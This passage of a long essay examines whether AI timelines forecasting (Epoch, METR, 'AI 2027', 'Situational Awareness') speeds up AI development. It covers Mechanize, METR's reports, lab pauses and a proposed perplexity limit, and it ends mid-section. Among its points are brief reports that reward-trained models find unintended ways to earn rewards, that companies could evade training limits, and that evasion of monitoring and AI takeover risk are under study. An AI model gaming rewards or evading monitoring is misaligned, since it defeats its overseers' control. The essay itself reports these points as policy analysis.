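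Their simulated workplaces are environments for reinforcement learning. A model gets a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a computer to do it with. Software grades the result, and the developer uses the grade as a reward in training. Building these environments is much like building a benchmark, because both require someone to invent realistic tasks and decide what counts as success. The main difference is whether the score is reported or used for training.

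Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch, and that Besiroglu and Ege Erdil planned to stay for another month or so. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Someone commented on the old thread that Claybrough's question now looked extremely prescient.

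The news showed that people who had studied AI progress at Epoch now wanted to speed it up, but not that developers had been using Epoch's research. Critics asked whether Mechanize would use Epoch's benchmarks and, if so, whether it would have to pay for them, but nobody in the argument had evidence that Mechanize used them.

Several people defended the founders or Epoch. They said Epoch had set out to understand AI and had never promised to slow it down. They also said the founders had long been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk, so nobody had much reason to feel deceived. Another argument was that if an institute hires only people who expect AGI soon and fear it, its forecasts will repeat those beliefs. One of the three founders thought AGI was still 30 to 40 years away, so at least this founder wasn't drawn into the business by fear of an imminent AGI or hope for one.

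The critics had a good answer to the point about hiring. People can disagree about the risk and still agree not to use what they learn at a forecasting institute to start a company that speeds up AI. Without a norm like this, AI safety researchers have a reason to tell forecasters less, which makes the forecasts worse. But the norm would be hard to enforce. Contracts that stop people from founding companies are legally doubtful in many places, and strong social pressure might drive away the dissenters that a good forecasting institute needs.

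In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. Some donors may have expected to support work on AI safety, but Epoch's leaders had become less worried about AI by the time Epoch spent the money. The donors still got the data and forecasts they had paid for.

### Is faster AI bad?

Barnett, who had publicly made the case for AI forecasting in 2023, doesn't see speeding up AI as a fault. He thinks faster AI will bring large medical, technological and economic benefits to people alive today, and that it won't predictably cause long-term harms big enough to outweigh them.

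Mechanize later decided to start with software engineering, which alarmed its critics even more, because AI that writes software could set off the feedback loop in Davidson's model. Barnett considers such a runaway loop unlikely. Without it, automating programming is worth roughly what programmers earn and is no more dangerous than automating another well-paid office job. Barnett also said that even if the loop were likely, this work would not be bad in expectation. So evidence about the loop might change how much acceleration Barnett expects from Mechanize, but probably not whether Barnett welcomes it.

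Sevilla stayed at Epoch but supported what the founders were doing. He wrote that he "selfishly" cared about his friends and family benefiting from AI, and that whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20 could make a big difference to his older relatives. Some readers objected that people whose work affects everyone should be impartial. Others replied that a politician does nothing wrong by wanting a better world for their own children, because they can only get it by improving the world for other people's children too.

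Sevilla also gave a hypothetical example in which waiting 100 years would cut the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent. He would refuse, since nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then. If the wait cut the risk a hundredfold, he would seriously consider it. But that would leave a risk of 0.15 percent, less than one percentage point below the 1 percent he had refused. He was probably expressing how much he would lose from a century's delay, rather than stating exactly how much risk reduction would justify it. He added that he didn't think anyone was facing such a choice.

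This disagreement makes Epoch's record harder to judge. Under its publication policy, Epoch considers whether the harm of publishing outweighs the benefits, and someone who wants AI to arrive slightly sooner won't count a slight acceleration as harm. Sevilla was open about this, but a donor who assumed in 2022 that Epoch would treat acceleration as a harm could no longer rely on that in 2025.

### Mechanize since its founding

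Mechanize has survived so far, though some of its defenders expected it to disappear, as many start-ups with grand aims do. By 2026, it was selling training environments to "the leading AI labs", which use them to teach models to add features to programs, reorganise code and find faults. It trains no models itself. An aggregator, Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, lists an investment of $9.1 million in April 2026 that valued the company at $500 million, which would give the new investors less than 2 percent of it.

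According to a 2026 job advert by Mechanize, the company has about 20 people, and its backers include Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. It is recruiting a research engineer to build tests for misaligned behaviour at $500,000 a year, more than the base salary it offers its software engineers. If it sells good tests of that kind, the skills that speed up AI could also help developers notice when a model is doing something dangerous.

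The reinforcement learning environments that Mechanize sells matter to AI progress. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) argues that major gains in ability have been coming from using more compute for reinforcement learning, and this kind of training needs tasks that software can grade. But developers can build environments themselves or buy them elsewhere, so Mechanize speeds up progress only to the extent that its environments are better than the alternatives, and only its customers could measure that difference.

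In "The future of AI is already written", Mechanize's founders argued that full automation is coming whatever anybody does, so people may as well take part. Drago (2025) rejects this in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. Even if Mechanize is right about where AI is heading, the date may not be fixed. A company that wants to automate the economy "as soon as possible" must think its own work can affect the timing.

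### What reached developers

*The Economist* and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, used Epoch's early compute data, and Open Philanthropy used its work on algorithms. Sevilla has pointed out that "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness", two widely read warnings about rapid AI progress, both rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with them. This is a good reason to think the research is useful to people who fear AI as well as to people who want to build it. It also means some of Epoch's influence on developers and governments, for better or worse, may have come through other people's writing.

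Claybrough was right about what Epoch publishes, too. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes research into the "drivers and bottlenecks of AI progress" and a commitment to publish by default. Epoch now presents itself as neutral and wants to help anyone working towards good outcomes from AI, "from governments to entrepreneurs". It also sells research and advice to companies, although the two partners it names there are a Stanford University project and a British government department. But none of the critics has produced an investor's memo or a developer's plan that relied on Epoch's findings. The claim that investors or developers acted on those findings is an inference, and it is weaker for leading developers, which have their own data, than for investors.

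The evidence for benchmarks is more solid, because OpenAI has admitted testing o3 on FrontierMath and Epoch has confirmed that it handed over most of the solutions. The claim that this improved any later model is again an inference. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch researchers Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that AIs are sometimes trained to the test. They tried to avoid this problem by testing models on work that Epoch's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. Tasks like these measure useful ability better than exam questions do, so they would also make better training material if a developer obtained them and the grading criteria.

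Of the ways Epoch might have sped up AI, only the departure of its staff can be traced all the way to a product that developers use. Three researchers left Epoch, founded Mechanize and sold training environments to leading labs. Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, was one of their first investors. Epoch may well have given the founders skills, contacts and a reputation that they then used at Mechanize, but they could have acquired much of this elsewhere. Sevilla says he had opportunities to join major AI labs himself, so his colleagues could probably have found jobs there too. In those jobs they might have sped up AI by about as much, without anyone blaming Epoch.

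Of the seven founders Epoch AI listed in 2022, only Besiroglu left for Mechanize. Lennart Heim went on to lead research on compute policy at RAND, and Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Anyone who counts Mechanize as a harm of funding Epoch should count Heim's and Hobbhahn's work as a benefit, with the same allowance for what they would have done anyway.

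## How companies, investors, governments and the public responded to forecasts

Many people who have seen Epoch's data probably found it in "Situational Awareness" or "AI 2027". The known readers of these forecasts include investors and a vice president of the United States, so their responses are a better test of whether forecasts speed up AI through money and rivalry than anything on Epoch's own website. Some responses are on record because readers invested based on a forecast or discussed it publicly. We can only guess at others from their timing, as when a budget rises a few months after a forecast comes out.

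### "Situational Awareness" and its fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays about 165 pages long. He estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added another factor of about three, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He extended these trends and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and predicted that the government would eventually run a national AGI project.

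The essays gave both a date and a path, which participants in the 2021 debate thought riskier than giving a date alone. But by 2024 the leading developers were already on that path, so they could learn little about methods from the essays. Investors could learn more, because the essays explained why AI companies would need enormous amounts of chips, data centres and electricity.

Aschenbrenner acted on this himself by starting an investment fund with the same name. Its backers include Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman, who also paid for the FrontierMath pilot. According to The Wall Street Journal, the fund had more than $1.5 billion by August 2025 and had gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of that year.

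The link between forecast and investment is unusually clear here, but the effect on AI development was probably small. Much of the fund's money goes into shares on the stock market. When it buys shares in a chip maker, the money goes to another investor, not directly to the company. Strong demand can raise the share price and let the company raise new money on better terms, but $1.5 billion is little compared with the more than $300 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together planned to spend in 2025, much of it on data centres. The essays may have persuaded much larger investors to make the same investments, but that influence is presumed, and AI spending was already rising steeply before June 2024.

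A company that expects AGI soon won't necessarily spend more freely. In the podcast episode *Dario Amodei*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive whether the company was spending too little on compute given its timelines. Amodei thought "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only a few years away, but he answered that revenue could lag behind the technology, and that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for the early date and was wrong by a year. A forecast can justify spending up to the present value of AGI, but a company that has to pay its suppliers in the meantime will spend much less than that.

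### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure in timelines research is probably METR's time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. Its researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on them. The shortest took a few seconds and the longest about a working day. The researchers then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

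P = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

P is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *b* determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance is one half. If a model has a horizon of one hour and *b* is 1, it should complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. It fails at half of hour-long tasks and may finish the others in minutes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for an hour.

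Small changes in the trend make a big difference to forecasts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with the historical seven months. Growing from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at the historical pace and less than three at the 2025 pace.

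The best-documented users of METR's measure are other forecasters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's revised measure showed faster growth. The update called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding.

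By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less satisfied with the time-horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they complained that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already made these programmers twice as fast, and would have to make them 20 times as fast for full automation. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, or May 2028.

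Much of the evidence for these inputs came from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In this case, information flowed from a leading developer to forecasters, whereas the argument against timelines research requires the reverse.

Developers and investors also use METR's results. The safety documentation that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 included METR's assessment, which put the model's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital extended METR's trend in an essay for company founders. It projected that AI agents would reliably do a full day of expert work by 2028 and a full year of it by 2034, and encouraged founders to build products for those abilities. OpenAI used the measure to describe a finished model and Sequoia used it in a sales pitch, so neither case shows that anyone trained a model differently or raised a budget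 because of it.

Such measures could still contribute to a race between AI companies. A public ranking gives every company a position to defend, and investors can take a steep curve to mean that a company that falls behind now won't catch up. But METR says its job is to find out whether and when AI systems might cause catastrophic harm to society, and it can't warn the public about that without publishing. It keeps most of its tasks private, which makes them harder to train on. A developer also learns less from a time horizon than from a benchmark like FrontierMath, which OpenAI can run in-house on trial models. If METR's measure does speed up AI, it probably does so by attracting investment and increasing competition.

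### Readers in Washington

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI systems could take over AI research, with superintelligence following within months. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company and its government press on because they fear China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop in time to rebuild the system more safely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending either course. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Anyone who went by the title alone therefore got an earlier date than their median forecasts.

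The most senior known reader of these forecasts is JD Vance, the American vice president (Axios, *First look*, 2026). He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could order a pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and the United States could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He seems to have taken the danger seriously but seen the race with China as a reason not to stop.

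It's hard to find any effect of Vance's reading of "AI 2027" on policy. The administration's course was much the same before and after the scenario came out in April 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, Vance had already said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. In July the administration published an AI plan called "Winning the Race".

The evidence linking "Situational Awareness" to government rivalry is no stronger. In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, which closely resembles the project Aschenbrenner had predicted. But the commission was already focused on the threat from China and could easily have reached this conclusion without him.

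The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has since become openly political. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, it wanted to slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. "AI 2027" probably won the proposal a much larger audience than it would otherwise have had, which anyone who favours a slowdown would count as a benefit of forecasting.

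### Do shorter timelines alarm the public?

In "Future Shock or Future Shrug?", Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how forecasts of AI timelines affect public opinion by running a survey experiment with about 2,400 American adults in 2024. Some respondents read that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. All were then asked when people would lose jobs to automation, and whether the government should respond with policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. People who read a forecast expected job losses slightly sooner, but their support for the policies barely changed, and a nearer date had little more effect than a distant one.

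The experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 600 people in each of four groups, researchers can reliably detect differences of about a sixth of a standard deviation or more, which is about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly. The experiment would often have missed a shift of three or four points, which would matter in an election.

The response may also have been weak because the dates didn't surprise people. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a nationally representative survey of Americans from 2023. The median respondent expected AGI within two years and superintelligence within five, excluding people who thought these would never arrive. So by 2024, a forecast of 2026 roughly matched what many Americans already believed, and 2030 may even have sounded reassuring. Most respondents also already supported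 slowing down advanced AI, which left fewer people for a forecast to persuade.

Executives may react differently from survey respondents, who read a paragraph and answer some questions with no budget to spend and no competitor to fear. An executive may hear the same forecast repeatedly from staff and investors, and can double an order for chips the next day. But executives at leading developers have much better evidence than a public forecast and might ignore it. Survey averages also won't show the effect if only one reader in a thousand takes a forecast very seriously, though that reader could be a minister or run a large company.

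### METR's report from inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. These figures are uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

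METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was treating timelines research as an information hazard, although the redactions also protected its commercial lead. The public got a conclusion about the speed of progress but could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

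Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Its model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November, even with its most bullish author's assumptions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They name the METR report as the biggest reason for the change, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

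Some observers thought people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that shorter timelines were justified, but argued that people should have updated earlier because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this pace for months. If so, outsiders mostly learned from the report what the leading developers already knew. The report could still matter to investors and governments, because many of them had probably not believed the companies.

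People drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, debated Kokotajlo later that month. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. They agreed that either number was high enough to require a serious plan.

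### Paul Christiano's call for a pause

Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member speaking as a private citizen, gave his estimates in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists METR's finding among the things that had changed Christiano's view, along with hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

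Christiano wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If the companies later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their methods and race ahead. Better security would take months, possibly a year. He admitted that few people shared his view.

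This is the clearest case of evidence about timelines making someone influential more cautious. It also suggests that stolen algorithms risk speeding up AI much more than published forecasts do, because a thief gets the working method.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (parameters) and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

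Amodei did not cite a public forecast among his reasons. He had already called for a slowdown in September, before METR's report. Before that, in the summer letter covered by *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, staff at several AI companies had asked for the means to slow development. Anthropic had also supplied the data behind METR's findings, so it hardly needed the report to learn that its own research was speeding up.

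In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example works best when the company is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this and other measures would delay AI.

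| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, while other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Developers wait 60–90 days after every model improvement, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

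The first figure is small because researchers keep working on algorithms during the six weeks, so the postponed model starts from better methods and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop in which each AI helps build the next, but only if Anthropic, which has adopted the wait as an experiment, keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

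Both men could be right about the six-week pause, because Amodei compared it with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland estimated when dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic could lose much of its lead without delaying the field by more than a few days. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which was a further sacrifice.

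### A speed limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of brake on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity is another way to express the loss from the scaling laws:

perplexity = *e*^loss

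A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, meaning it is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

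He was therefore using a forecasting tool as a safety limit. Publishing the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", in Pachocki's words, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage to OpenAI. In the race models, though, rivals who learn how close they are may become more careful or less.

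Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict the same file equally well but one splits it into 50 percent more tokens, that model's loss per token is a third lower, for example 0.6 instead of 0.9. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but the companies also test their models on different private code.

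The most detailed reply came from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect what the model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3.

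Kaplan also argued that companies could easily evade the limit by changing training in a way that worsened the measured loss without making the model worse. His objection most relevant to acceleration was that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can find ways to earn them that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

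If Kaplan is right, a measure meant to slow AI development could redirect research towards a riskier method. It would also raise demand for the kind of environments that Mechanize sells. This hasn't happened, since companies have only discussed such limits. Pachocki had also proposed using other measures as well. Kaplan suggested tracking a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies would find it harder to escape limits on all of these by switching training methods.

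### Did the forecasts change the pace?

Amodei and Pachocki made their November proposals soon after several alarming forecasts, but the companies had begun to act earlier. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that their company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, two months before METR's report. The Rupture Brief also reports this pause. It is more likely that progress inside the companies alarmed both their leaders and the forecasters who gained access to their data than that the forecasts led the companies to slow down. Older forecasts such as "AI 2027" may have prepared people to take that progress seriously, but the companies' stated reasons don't confirm this.

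On this record, forecasts have had only small effects on the speed of AI development, in both directions. "Situational Awareness" moved some money towards AI infrastructure, and METR's report helped lead Christiano, the AI Futures Project and probably others to call for a slowdown. However, the public record may make forecasts seem to slow development more than they do, because companies gladly announce that they are slowing down for safety but have good reason to keep quiet if a forecast has frightened them into speeding up.

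## How forecasters weigh the benefits of publishing against the risk

If forecasts change the pace of AI only slightly, even a modest benefit can justify publishing them. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, argued for such benefits in a 2023 talk. He agreed that it hardly matters whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2038. He was more worried that people kept preparing for the wrong kind of AI. In 2013, an informed observer would probably have expected a program that searches through possible actions for the best one. By 2018, many people expected systems that learn by trial and error in complex simulated environments, and by 2023 most expected something like a much larger ChatGPT. Safety research that suits one of these kinds of AI may be useless for another.

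Barnett's main example was whether better hardware or better software contributes more to AI progress. If hardware matters more, a government that wants to slow AI down should control access to chips. If software matters more, it should find out where the best researchers work and try to influence them. But a company that wants to go faster can use the same answer to decide whether to buy more chips or hire more researchers.

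He also asked how software improves. Perhaps clever people think of better algorithms, in which case clever AI systems could do the same and set off a feedback loop. Or perhaps researchers mostly try things until something works, in which case the pace depends on how many experiments they can run, and smarter AI would help less. Anyone preparing for a sudden burst of progress needs to know which account is right, and so does a developer deciding how to divide its chips between running experiments and running AI researchers.

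Some forecasting questions carry less of this risk. Barnett wanted to know how gradually AI will transform the economy, because society will solve more safety problems by itself if it has more warning, leaving safety researchers free to work on the rest. The answer would help researchers choose projects without revealing much about how to build AI, though a forecast of very sudden change could frighten governments into a race.

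### How accurate are the forecasts?

Governments and safety researchers gain from a forecast only if it is roughly right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

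| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd expected 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030 | 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
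| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | The median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024, expected this around 2054 | September 2026 |

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there have been none.

Forecasts that are too slow do less to speed up AI, because investors and governments hurry only when a predicted date is earlier than they expected. Most of the forecasts in the table would have reassured them, but anyone who used those forecasts to plan safety work or regulation would now be behind schedule. "AI 2027" was among the most accurate, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario. That made it one of the most useful forecasts for planning, and also one of the most likely to alarm a rival.

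Todd also notes that people would have done pretty well by listening to company leaders and assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18. This is awkward for independent forecasters, since anyone could have followed that rule without reading their research. But nobody could have known in early 2025 how much to discount what the leaders said, and many people reasonably suspected them of exaggerating to attract investors. Outside forecasts gave those people a reason to take the leaders more seriously.

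Even careful forecasts can change too quickly to plan around. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's new model moved the expected date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Improvements to the model, mainly in how it treated AI's contribution to AI research, accounted for more of this change than new evidence about AI did. Eli Lifland's median, after adjusting for the model's limitations, was mid-2032. Eleven months later, he and his co-authors all expected AI that could replace the best human researchers, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027. A grantmaker who had put off spending because of the new model would have had to reverse that decision within a year.

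### Do timelines change what anyone does?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that most updates to timelines make no difference to what people should do. She says people have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close. In her view, a good plan should work whether AI arrives a little sooner or later, and a plan that depends on every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people drop promising projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse.

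Some replies listed decisions that depend on timing. If the most important choices about AI will come before January 2029, the current American administration will make them, and anyone hoping to influence them has reason to get to know Republicans. Students have to decide whether a doctorate will take too long, and donors whether to spend now or save. Safety researchers need to know whether the most dangerous systems will resemble today's, because that determines how useful current experiments are.

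Most of these decisions need only a rough date. One commenter thought it mattered whether AGI was two, five, 20 or many more years away, but thought the evidence was too weak to support a more precise estimate. Another pointed out that if AI is going to cause 90 percent unemployment, the government needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven.

Forecasters could often withhold detail without losing much of the benefit of publishing. Students and donors don't need to know which algorithms account for recent progress, but regulators may need to know whether chips or algorithms matter more before they decide what to regulate.

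Another commenter on Elmore's post worried that an investor who came to believe in short timelines, but not in the danger, would rush to put "briefcases full of cash" into AI. Ben West replied that he had feared the same before publishing a paper, apparently METR's paper on time horizons, but that it hadn't happened. The venture capitalists he heard from wanted to back small companies that build products on top of existing models, since few funds are big enough to invest in the leading developers. He hadn't noticed any jump in Nvidia's share price either.

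West's experience is useful because he had looked for the harm he was worried about. But he wrote only weeks after METR introduced its measure, and Sequoia's essay encouraging founders to build for METR's trend came nine months later. He also admitted that the investors who contacted him might not be typical. Someone like Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, probably thinks he already has better information, in which case, West pointed out, publishing does little harm.

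### Christiano's estimates

In 2023, three years before he called for a pause, Paul Christiano made the most detailed attempt to weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks. The team that later became METR was deciding how much to publish about its tests of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task in steps. It asked Christiano, who had helped start the project, to explain his view. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued for sharing the tasks, the results and discussions of what agents could and couldn't do. He also favored sharing details of agent design that might slightly improve on existing agents, if the results were hard to explain without them.

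He accepted that this might speed up AI, but expected slower progress later to offset a substantial part of the speedup. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and far less on agents, so published results might only bring forward easy improvements that developers would otherwise have made once more money went into agents. He guessed that each day of speedup gained this way would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

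Christiano also thought an extra day later on was worth about twice as much as one in 2023, because many more researchers would be working on dangerous behaviour and could study it in systems close to the ones they feared. Governments seemed to respond mainly to what AI could already do, and he thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was far better than two a few years earlier.

These guesses can be put into a simple sum. Let *g* be the give-back, in days, from speeding up AI by one day, and let *v* be the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net change in useful time is

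−1 + *g* × *v*.

With Christiano's central guesses, this is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. AI still arrives half a day sooner, but the half day people get back makes up for the day they lose, because preparation is twice as productive then. By this measure, acceleration does no harm as long as *g* × *v* is at least 1.

| Give-back *g* | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
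|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Even if a later day is worth exactly twice as much, Christiano's range for the give-back allows anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. His estimate therefore doesn't settle whether this kind of acceleration is good or bad. He said he was ambivalent about it and strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents on purpose.

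The give-back can also be negative, meaning a speed-up now causes a further speed-up later. Christiano points out that the give-back must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by one day makes AI arrive exactly one day sooner. He thought it was probably positive for software and for spending on machine learning, and well below zero for more and better compute. If the give-back is −0.5 and a later day is worth twice as much, a one-day speed-up loses two days of useful time.

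This matters for timelines research because investors are more likely than developers to learn something from a public forecast. If a forecast leads a company to buy existing chips a year early, Christiano's reasoning suggests that some of the gain will be lost later, because further growth has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips. If the forecast leads a manufacturer to build an extra factory, it will add to the supply of compute for years, and the initial gain could well grow instead of shrinking.

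### Five to ten times the cost

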